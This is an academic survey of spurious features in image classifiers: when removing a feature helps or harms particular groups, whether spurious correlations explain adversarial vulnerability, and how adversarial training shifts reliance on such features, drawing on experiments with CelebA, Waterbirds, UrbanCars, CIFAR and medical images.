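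Khani and Liang's main result, Proposition 1, gives the exact condition under which removal raises the squared error on a test group. The label and the spurious feature must be related with the same sign in the uncovered directions as in the covered ones, where each uncovered direction counts according to how much the group varies along it. The weight $w$ must also be less than twice the best value for the uncovered directions. If $w$ is larger than that, the full model overcorrects so much that a weight of zero would be better. In the two-feature example, the best weight is $2/\alpha$ and the actual weight is 1, so the limit is again $\alpha = 4$.

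The condition depends on the test group, so removal can help one group and harm another. Suppose there are three core features, the true weights are $[2, 2, 2]$, and $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. After training on the single example $[1, 0, 0]$, the full model has effective weights $[2, 2, -2]$ on the core features, and the core model has weights $[2, 0, 0]$. Removing $s$ raises the error for examples that vary mainly in $z_2$ and lowers it for those that vary mainly in $z_3$.

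Khani and Liang draw two corollaries about conditions that might seem to make removal safe:

- **Disjoint features.** The label and the spurious feature may depend on entirely different core features, as a bird's species and its background do in Waterbirds. For any such pair of rules, one can construct training data and two test sets such that removal raises the error on one test set and lowers it on the other.
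- **Balanced data.** The spurious feature may be independent of the label in both training and test data. Removal can still raise or lower the error, depending on the core features.

Both corollaries require at least four core features and too few training examples to determine the weights. They show that a developer can't predict the effect of removal just from the relation between the label and the spurious feature. Khani and Liang chose the core features to produce each outcome, so the corollaries don't establish how often removal does harm.

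### Celebrity photographs and paired digits

Khani and Liang trained small networks to predict whether people in CelebA photographs were wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 runs. It includes a third model, which they trained by robust self-training.

| Group | Share of images | Full model | Core model | Core model with self-training |
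|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

Removing the spurious feature lowered overall accuracy by one point, but the changes within groups were much larger. Accuracy rose by almost 26 points for people wearing earrings but no lipstick and fell by 11 points for people wearing both. The groups that lost accuracy were people wearing both and people wearing neither, who make up about two thirds of the images.

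The full model is also fragile. Its accuracy fell to 66.7% when Khani and Liang gave each image whichever value of the earrings feature was worst for the model's prediction. The core model doesn't use that feature, so its accuracy stayed at 82.5%.

They also built Double-MNIST, whose images each show two handwritten digits side by side. The label is the left digit, and the right digit matches it in 90% of images. Removal lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% where the digits matched and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% where they differed. The left digit alone determines the label, so missing information does not explain the overall loss.

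The accuracy gap between the models with and without the spurious feature narrowed as Khani and Liang added labelled training images. In their linear theory, the gap disappears once the training examples span every direction in the feature space, because both models then recover the true weights. The loss of accuracy from removing the feature is therefore largely due to having too little data.

The experiments used two-layer networks with 128 hidden units and 1,000 labelled images, so they are weak evidence of how large the loss would be in a large network with extensive pretraining. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, replacing backgrounds even raised accuracy on the original ImageNet-9 pictures.

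Removal here also meant only withholding a separate input, not cutting out part of the image. With the earrings feature, the core model lost the input stating whether the person wore earrings but still received the whole photograph. In Double-MNIST, it lost the label of the right digit but still received both digits. The core models could therefore still have picked up the spurious feature from the pixels.

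### Robust self-training

Unlabelled images can recover much of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used robust self-training, a method that other researchers had developed to protect models against small perturbations:

1. Train the full model on the labelled images.
2. Use it to predict labels for a large set of unlabelled images for which the spurious feature is known.
3. Train a new model, without the spurious feature, on the true labels and the predicted ones together.

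In the two-feature example, the full model's predictions on unlabelled data follow $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. With enough varied examples, the new model learns those weights directly, without using $s$. Khani and Liang prove that in the linear setting it makes exactly the same predictions as the full model, including the wrong ones. If $\alpha = -1$, it learns $[2, -1]$, which is worse than the core model's $[2, 0]$.

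With 50,000 unlabelled images, self-training recovered 0.7 of the one point of accuracy lost on CelebA and kept nearly all of the gain for people wearing only earrings. On Double-MNIST it recovered the whole loss but restored most of the inequality between groups, as accuracy on images with different digits fell from 64.1% to 56.7%, close to the full model's 53.4%. Self-training made the model insensitive to the removed input on both datasets.

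### When removing one spurious feature strengthens another

An image may contain several spurious features, and removing one can increase a model's reliance on the rest. Khani and Liang show this with true weights $[2, 2, 2]$ and two spurious features,

$$s_1 = z_1 - 3z_2, \qquad s_2 = z_1 - 3z_3.$$

The only training example is $[1, 0, 0]$ with $y = 2$. With both $s_1$ and $s_2$ available, the minimum-norm solution divides the total weight of 2 equally among $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, or 2/3 each. Removing $s_2$ raises the weights on $z_1$ and $s_1$ to 1 each, which moves the model's effective weight on $z_2$ from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2.

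In Khani and Liang's CelebA experiment, removing hair colour from a model that also used earrings modestly reduced accuracy for people wearing only earrings, from 37.0% to 33.3%.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found much larger shifts on UrbanCars, a dataset they built by pasting cars onto backgrounds. Models must tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of training images. Some models used group labels for both spurious features, and others used them for only one. The table gives average accuracy on data like the training data, and the points lost when the background, the second object or both don't match the car.

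| Training | Average accuracy | Loss, background wrong | Loss, object wrong | Loss, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

Correcting for the background alone more than doubled the loss when the object was wrong, and correcting for the object alone doubled the loss when the background was wrong. DFR showed a weaker form of the same pattern. But both partial corrections reduced the loss on the hardest images, where both cues were wrong.

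Li and colleagues found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on altered pictures to reduce its reliance on texture or on backgrounds. Each correction partly worked, but the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points.

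The ImageNet results are weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a six-point difference in the carton class is three images. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by half a point more after the texture correction than before it, and by slightly less after the background correction.

### Why the worst group can still improve

In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), Alavi gives a simple model that explains both the shifts and the improvement on the hardest images. It assumes that the features are independent given the label and that the classifier adds up their evidence. A feature that matches the label with probability $\rho$ contributes

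$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

towards the right answer when it matches and against it when it doesn't.

Suppose the car's shape matches the label in 90% of images, the background in 95% and the second object in 80%. Their contributions are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. If only the background is wrong, the total is $2.20 - 2.94 + 1.39 = 0.65$, and the answer is right. If the developer randomises the object in training so that the classifier ignores it, the total for the same image falls to −0.74 and the answer is wrong, because the object's contribution no longer helps offset the background's. When the background and the object are both wrong, ignoring the object raises the total from −2.13 to −0.74.

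Within this model, Alavi proves that randomising another spurious feature never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy in particular groups. The classifier labels every group correctly once the core feature outweighs the remaining spurious features combined. In the example, randomising only the background is enough, since the core feature's weight of 2.20 exceeds the remaining spurious weight of 1.39.

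Alavi tested these predictions on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second spurious feature. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds for which only the watermark was wrong. Randomising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds for which only the background was wrong. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when the background was random, 85.8% when the watermark was random, and 98.2% when both were.

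The guarantee depends on changing one spurious feature and nothing else. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested methods that instead delete directions from the features of a frozen CLIP network. On UrbanCars, an ordinary linear classifier trained on those features reached 38.7% worst-group accuracy. PRISM, which asks a language model to name the likely spurious features and then suppresses them, reached 3.2%. Giving PRISM the correct names raised this only to 17.7%, and its overall accuracy was still 13 points below the ordinary classifier's.

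Mertia and colleagues found that the directions for the background and the second object overlap strongly, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. They suggest that removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use, and that removing several can also delete information about the class. Their own method, PRISM, transforms the same CLIP features to separate similar-looking images of different classes, and they report a worst-group accuracy of 81.2%. The original features therefore already contained the information the classifier needed to reach that accuracy.

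To counter shifting reliance, Li and colleagues train a separate last layer for each type of altered picture and combine the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, this Last Layer Ensemble lost at most 5.9 points when cues were wrong, and its average accuracy was 96.7%, less than a point below standard training. But the method requires a list of the spurious features, and an incomplete list can do harm. In another experiment, Alavi added eight artificial cues to pictures of cats and dogs and randomised four of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only the other cues were wrong.

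## Do spurious features cause adversarial vulnerability?

Developers remove spurious features, such as the lake behind a gull, to protect a classifier against changes in background. Some researchers expect this to protect it against adversarial examples too. They think faint, calculated noise can fool a network only because the network has learned correlations that don't determine the label. The best-known experiment behind this idea, from 2019, showed that this noise contains real information about the classes, but it did not test whether that information is spurious.

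### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ that the budget $\Delta$ allows:

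$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can reverse that correlation by perturbing the input. Standard training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor robust features over equally useful non-robust ones.

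To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which little else could help a network:

1. Train a classifier in the standard way on ordinary images.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the classifier answer "cat".
4. Put the result, which still looks like a dog to people, into a new training set with the label "cat".
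5. Train a new network on the relabelled set and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

In one version they chose the new class at random for each image. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". The table gives accuracy in percent on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
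|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is more convincing, although its accuracy is lower. When the new class is random, the perturbation may also slightly change features that people can see, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh that traced a small amount of the accuracy to this leakage. Under the fixed rule, images that visibly show dogs are always labeled "cat", so a network that had learned only from the visible animals would call every test dog a cat and score close to 0%.

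Ilyas and colleagues infer that a perturbation making a network label a dog as a cat carries information that also identifies real cats in new photographs. Networks would then be vulnerable partly because they learn features that generalise, and not just because they overfit to accidents in the training set. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have learned similar features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule set, and those that learned more from it were also more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

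*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that these features are useful on natural data and suggests that people may miss them because human perception is limited.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They altered images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses, then trained a new network on them in the standard way. The new network gained some robustness without being trained on adversarial examples. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). At an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, the new network correctly classified 42.2% of attacked images, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At 8/255, its accuracy was only 2.0%. Crawford and colleagues found signs that non-robust features had returned during the new training despite the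 filtering.

### From non-robust to spurious

Calling these features spurious takes a further argument. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, supply one in the form of a causal graph. An image $X$ has two causes, the content $C$ (what makes the bird a gull) and the style $S$ (everything else). Content and style are independent, and only the content determines the label $Y$:

$$S \rightarrow X \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y.$$

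Style and label are unrelated across all images, but they become related once the image is fixed. Suppose gulls are pale, crows are dark, and the light is bright or dim regardless of which bird is present. A gull in dim light and a crow in bright light both look mid-grey in a photograph. Among photographs where the bird looks mid-grey, bright light therefore means a crow and dim light means a gull.

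Zhang and colleagues then compare the label's distribution for a natural image $X$ with its distribution for an attacked image $\tilde X$, splitting each by style:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_s P(s \mid X)\,P(Y \mid X, s), \qquad P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde X) = \sum_s P_\theta(s \mid \tilde X)\,P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde X, s).$$

The subscript $\theta$ marks an attack designed for a network with those parameters. The two distributions can differ because the style has changed or because the relation between style and label has changed. An invisible perturbation can't change the style much; for example, it can't replace fur with feathers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacker must be exploiting the relation between style and label, and that networks are vulnerable because they rely too heavily on this spurious correlation.

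The argument by elimination doesn't quite work, because the term $P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde X, s)$ depends on the image as well as the style. A perturbation that altered the gull's fine detail would therefore change the term too.

The graph also leaves out the usual kind of spurious feature. Style in the graph is independent of the label overall, whereas the background in Waterbirds matches the label in 95% of training images. In the example with the mid-grey bird, a classifier should use the light, because there is no other way to tell the gull from the crow. So it isn't obvious that a network would do better to ignore the correlation that the graph produces.

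### The cost of giving up non-robust features

If non-robust features carry real information, a network that ignores them should lose accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this loss is unavoidable for some data distributions, even with unlimited training examples.

In their example the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature $x_1$ equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95, and otherwise equals its opposite. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

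With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift every weak feature towards the wrong class, which changes the average's mean to $-0.03y$. Its sign then matches the label only 0.1% of the time. The same attacker can't reverse $x_1$, because that would take a change of 2.

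A classifier could use $x_1$ alone and score 95% with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that anything more accurate must be less robust. If a classifier's accuracy on unaltered data is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the right-hand side is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 96% accuracy on unaltered data can have at most 76% accuracy under attack, and one with 99% can have at most 19%.

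In the 99% case, the strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples. To make errors on only 1% of the data, a classifier must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of that 5%. But an attacker can produce the same disagreement in the other 95% of examples by shifting the weak features. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so it again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, and is now wrong. It therefore gets at most one fifth of that 95% right, or 19% of all examples.

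Standard training favors accuracy over robustness in this trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the weak features are made slightly stronger, a standard linear classifier scores above 99% on unaltered data and below 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% on both.

The proof doesn't require a spurious feature. Together, the weak features predict the label better than the strong feature, $x_1$, and nothing in the example suggests that their relation to the label would change in other data. If anything, $x_1$ resembles the background in Waterbirds, which matches the bird in 95% of images and which no small perturbation can replace. A spurious feature could therefore improve accuracy under attack.

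### Whether the conflict is inherent

The main reply is that, unlike this data, photographs of different classes are well separated. Suppose any two images from different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Then no point can lie within $\epsilon$ of both, so a classifier could give every point within $\epsilon$ of an image that image's label. It would classify all the images correctly, even under any attack with budget $\epsilon$.

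The condition is easy to meet in the ℓ∞ norm. With a budget of 8/255, two CIFAR-10 images need to differ by more than 16/255, about 6% of the full range, in only one of their 3,072 values. Almost any two different photographs differ by that much. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, however, the classes overlap, so the attacker can make the weak features of one class look just like those of the other.

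Separation shows that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on a given collection of images, but not how to learn one that also recognises new images. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly accurate and robust classifiers may exist for standard datasets, with humans as the obvious candidate. They add that networks might still owe their high accuracy to non-robust features, in which case robust training would lower it. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier does exist, but only adversarial training finds it, while standard training finds a fragile one.

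In practice the gap is still large. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two ResNet50 networks that Crawford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | Budget 3/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 | 14.2 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 61 points at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about six. These results are for an ordinary network and are not the best achieved. The attack had to produce one particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer, so a stronger attack would lower the accuracy under attack.

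### Non-robust features need not be spurious

Core and spurious features can each be robust or non-robust, and birds provide plausible examples of all four combinations.

| | Hard to reverse with a small change | Easy to reverse with a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Core | the outline of the gull | a faint pattern in its feathers |
| Spurious | the lake behind it | traces of the camera or of JPEG compression |

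The relabelling experiment doesn't show which row of the table the perturbations belong to. Ilyas and colleagues drew the new network's training and test images from the same dataset, so a correlation peculiar to that dataset would have helped as much as one that holds everywhere.

There is also reason to doubt that spuriousness itself could make a network vulnerable. Imagine two identical sets of training photographs in which every gull has the same faint pattern on its wings. In the first set the pattern is part of the plumage, so it is a core feature. In the second it comes from the camera that took all the gull pictures, so it is spurious. Training on either set gives the same network, and the same perturbations fool it. Vulnerability to an attack depends on what the network has learned, but whether a feature is spurious depends partly on facts outside the training data.

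The weaker claim that attackers mostly exploit spurious features in real photographs could still be true. Handwritten digits, which have no scenery behind them, provide some evidence against it. CaaM, one of the networks with separate causal and spurious streams that Ness and colleagues compared, correctly classified 99.6% of unaltered digits but an average of only 18.3% under attack. Digits also vary in style, such as stroke thickness, so this result doesn't rule out spurious features.

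The causal account is better supported when the environment changes, the case that *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) addresses. But an attacker's noise doesn't change a background feature such as a lake, so the argument doesn't extend to adversarial examples without further evidence.

### What the success of CausalAdv shows

Zhang and colleagues offer the performance of their method, CausalAdv, as evidence for the causal account. Its spurious stream is meant to hold the style. If the weight on this stream is zero, CausalAdv reduces to ordinary adversarial training, and a variant of it reduces to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against consistency between clean and perturbed ones.

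The table compares each version with its ordinary counterpart on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. All results are percentages. The first two columns are for a ResNet-18 under a 20-step attack, and the last is for a larger network under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks.

| Method | Unaltered images | 20-step attack | AutoAttack, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.6 | 51.9 | 49.6 |
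| The same, with style stream | 80.4 | 54.4 | 51.6 |
| TRADES | 81.4 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| The same, with style stream | 81.2 | 54.6 | 54.1 |

The style stream adds between 0.9 and 2.5 points under attack. Nearly all the robustness comes from adversarial training, which requires no assumptions about content and style. In the first pair, the 2.5-point gain came with a 3.1-point loss on unaltered images.

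Even the small gain may not come from the causal graph. In Ness and colleagues' tests, the style stream held almost no information about the picture, so its classifier may produce the gain simply by constraining the shared features in more directions. Replacing the style directions with random ones would test this. If the gain stayed the same, the causal graph would not be the cause.

### Separate streams and accuracy under attack

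Ness and colleagues looked for a more direct link by training their four networks on three datasets and subjecting each of the 12 resulting models to seven attacks. The more independent a model's two streams were, the fewer points of accuracy it lost under attack (correlation −0.820, p = 0.001). They call this strong evidence that causal disentanglement helps robustness.

But separation did not correlate significantly with accuracy under attack (0.429). The difference matters because a model that is already inaccurate before an attack can lose little accuracy. The table shows each model's separation score and its accuracy in percent before and after attack.

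| Network | Adversarial training? | CIFAR-10: separation | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: separation | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | no | 0.930 | 35.1 → 23.3 | 0.905 | 15.2 → 9.2 |
| CaaM | no | 0.064 | 83.6 → 4.5 | 0.315 | 54.7 → 1.7 |
| CausalAdv | yes | 0.845 | 80.5 → 45.4 | 0.896 | 52.4 → 23.7 |
| DICE | yes | 0.332 | 79.3 → 39.7 | 0.196 | 52.1 → 22.3 |

CausalAdv's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 35.1 points under attack. CAMA's accuracy was 35.1% before any attack, so if every attack on it had succeeded, it would have lost the same number of points and looked equally robust by this measure.

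The two networks with the highest accuracy under attack, CausalAdv and DICE, are also the two that used adversarial training, so comparing them with each other controls for it. On CIFAR-100, CausalAdv's separation score is more than four times as high as DICE's, but its accuracy under attack is only 1.4 points higher. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack is 5.7 points higher. Within a single DICE training run, accuracy under attack fell after a certain point even as the streams became more independent.

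Ness and colleagues accept that four architectures and three fairly simple datasets are too few for definite conclusions. Their results are compatible with some benefit from separation, but adversarial training explains the ranking at least as well.

### Adversarial examples that use no feature at all

Some adversarial examples may not exploit features of the data, spurious or otherwise. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, noting that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs and measured how common they are.

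Their test relies on the fact that networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights tend to learn similar features. For each attacked network, they trained four more copies and averaged the copies' outputs, written $\tilde f$. If a perturbation has changed a feature of the data, the copies should respond to it too. If it exploits a blind spot of one network, they should hardly notice. The score is

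$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between natural images of the two classes}},$$

where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. A score of 1 means that, to the copies, the altered dog differs from the original as much as a real cat would. A score near 0 indicates a bug.

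Two checks support this interpretation. Crawford and colleagues designed adversarial examples not to affect the copies, and used them in the relabelling experiment. New networks trained on these examples scored 11.3% with random classes and 7.8% with the fixed rule, about the same as guessing. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples scored 62.0% and 33.4%. The bugs were also fragile. After a random flip, crop, small rotation or change of colour, the attacked network classified about 86% of them correctly again, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

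The table shows the percentage of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.1. A dash means no figure for that budget.

| Network | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Adversarially trained | – | – | 42.8 | 36.6 | 24.5 | 3.5 |

For a standard network, bugs account for most successful attacks at the smallest budget and almost none at 8/255. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation therefore fits well at 8/255, the budget researchers usually test. It is less complete for adversarially trained networks, where more than a third of successful attacks at 8/255 had a low score. Crawford and colleagues caution that bugs and feature-based examples probably lie on a continuous scale, so the threshold of 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary.

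The two weaknesses also have different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, it raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and reduced the share of low-scoring examples from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average perturbation needed to change the features that the copies respond to stayed at 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. A training method can therefore stop some attacks without making the network's features more robust, which would be hard to explain if reliance on spurious features were the only cause of vulnerability.

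### Useful non-robust features in medical images

Medical images matter for this question because hidden correlations, such as the type of scanner, are a known danger there. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment with random classes on five sets of small medical images. Networks trained on the relabelled images did better than chance on all five. They reached 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where it gives 50%. (These figures average the accuracy over the classes, because some classes are much larger than others.)

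Adversarial training, used to discourage non-robust features, lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 points. On tissue slides, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the standard networks scored almost zero and the adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%.

Mouton and colleagues then tested the networks on images degraded by blurring, noise, compression and contrast changes. On the tissue slides, the standard network scored 24.9% and the adversarially trained one 45.8%. On retinal scans, the figures were 27.7% and 60.9%. Adversarial training helped on every dataset except pneumonia.

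These results make non-robust features look more like spurious ones, since they predict the label on familiar images and fail on altered ones. However, blurring can destroy a faint core feature, such as the texture of diseased tissue, as easily as a trace of the scanner. The test therefore shows that the features are fragile, but it doesn't show that their relation to the disease is accidental. Scans from other hospitals would be more informative, and Mouton and colleagues suggest independently collected data as a next step. They also note that training on blurred and noisy images might have narrowed the gap.

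### Non-robust features that mislead on unaltered images

According to *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), non-robust features can also cause errors when nobody is attacking. The paper compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unaltered ImageNet validation images. Both were right on 66.1% of the images and both wrong on 19.6%. Only the standard network was right on 10.0%, and only the adversarially trained one on 4.3%. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy by 5.7 points overall, but it corrected the standard network's errors on about 2,100 images. With other architectures and attack budgets, the share of images that only the adversarially trained network got right ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%.

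Zhang and colleagues call these images jammed, and argue that their non-robust features lead the standard network to a wrong answer. When they filtered out the finest detail, the standard network's accuracy on the jammed images rose to 31.8%. But stronger filtering lowered its accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the images that only the standard network had classified correctly.

Zhang and colleagues next transplanted the fine detail of a jammed image onto an image that both networks had classified correctly. If the detail were misleading in itself, it should have misled the network there too, but it produced the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. They conclude that the detail misleads only in combination with the rest of its own image. A bird feeder or a lake, by contrast, can mislead a classifier in many different pictures.

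It isn't clear how much of this is due to non-robust features. By definition the standard network starts at 0% on the jammed images, so any change to them can only raise its accuracy. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the jammed set and 873 new ones in, as one would also expect if many of them were borderline. Two standard networks trained from different starting weights would also disagree about some images. Running the same analysis on such a pair would show how many jammed images to expect when neither network is robust.

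### An experiment to separate the accounts

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to vary how spurious a network's features are without changing how robust they are. Birds pasted onto plain blue or green backgrounds would work better than birds on photographs of lakes, because no small perturbation turns blue into green, whereas lake photographs also contain fine detail such as ripples. For a cue that is both spurious and faint, researchers could correlate JPEG settings with the classes, as Stojnić and colleagues did with ImageNet.

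The table shows what each account predicts if the networks all receive standard training.

| Change to the training images | If spurious correlations cause vulnerability | If non-robust features cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Background colour matches the bird in 95% of images instead of 50% | more vulnerable | no more vulnerable, perhaps less |
| JPEG setting matches the bird in 95% of images instead of at random | more vulnerable | more vulnerable |
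| Colour still matches in 95%, but the birds lose their fine detail | still vulnerable | less vulnerable |

Only the first and third changes are informative. Both accounts predict the same result for the JPEG settings, so an experiment on camera traces alone could not distinguish between them.

Standard networks already score close to zero at a budget of 8/255, so the experiment should measure the smallest perturbation that changes each network's answer. The researchers should also test every perturbation on copies of the network trained from other starting weights, and separately analyse the perturbations that fool only the original. Otherwise a change in the number of adversarial bugs could be mistaken for a change in the features.

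## Does adversarial training reduce reliance on spurious features?

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training often increases reliance on spurious features. If networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they rely on such features, adversarial training should have the opposite effect. But an invisible perturbation can hide the fine detail of a gull's feathers and can't remove the lake behind the gull, so adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on the lake, even when the gull alone is enough to classify ordinary pictures.

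### The adversarial loss in linear regression

Moayeri and colleagues first studied a model that predicts a number $Y$ as a weighted sum of features, $\theta \cdot X$, where the features and the noise follow normal distributions. Only the core features affect $Y$. The spurious features correlate with the core features but add no information about $Y$ once those are known.

An attacker may add any perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. The most this can change the prediction is $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $q$ is the dual norm, defined by $1/p + 1/q = 1$. What $\|\theta\|_q$ measures depends on the attack:

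- For an ℓ1 attack, whose budget limits the sum of all the changes, it is the largest weight.
- For an ℓ2 attack, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
- For an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of the absolute weights.

The attacker always pushes the prediction further from the true value, so an error of size $|e|$ grows to $|e| + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the model's ordinary squared error. Because the errors are normally distributed, their average size is $c_1\sigma$, with $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. Squaring the enlarged error and averaging gives the adversarial loss:

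$$\sigma^2 + 2c_1\sigma\,\epsilon\|\theta\|_q + \epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2 \;=\; c_2\sigma^2 + \big(c_1\sigma + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.36.$$

Standard training minimises $\sigma^2$ alone, so the best weights on the spurious features are zero. Adversarial training also penalises $\|\theta\|_q$, and moving some weight onto a spurious feature can reduce that term.

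### Why the norm matters

Suppose the label is the core feature plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, and the spurious feature is the core feature plus separate noise with standard deviation 0.2. One model uses only the core feature, with weights (1, 0), and another uses both, with weights (0.6, 0.4). Without an attack, their squared errors are 0.010 and 0.016. The table gives their adversarial losses at a budget of 0.5.

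| Attack | Core feature only | Weight divided |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ℓ2 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| ℓ∞, spurious feature multiplied by 3 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

An ℓ2 attacker can shift the first model's prediction by 0.5 by using the whole budget on the core feature. The second model divides its weight between the core and spurious features, so the best ℓ2 attack has to divide the budget too. It changes the core feature by 0.42 and the spurious one by 0.28, which shifts the prediction by only 0.36.

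An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by 0.5 at once, which shifts the prediction of either model by 0.5. The second model is therefore no more robust than the first, and its ordinary error is larger. This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If the feature is multiplied by 3, the model that uses it needs only a third of the weight on it (0.13) to make the same predictions, and the largest shift falls to 0.37.

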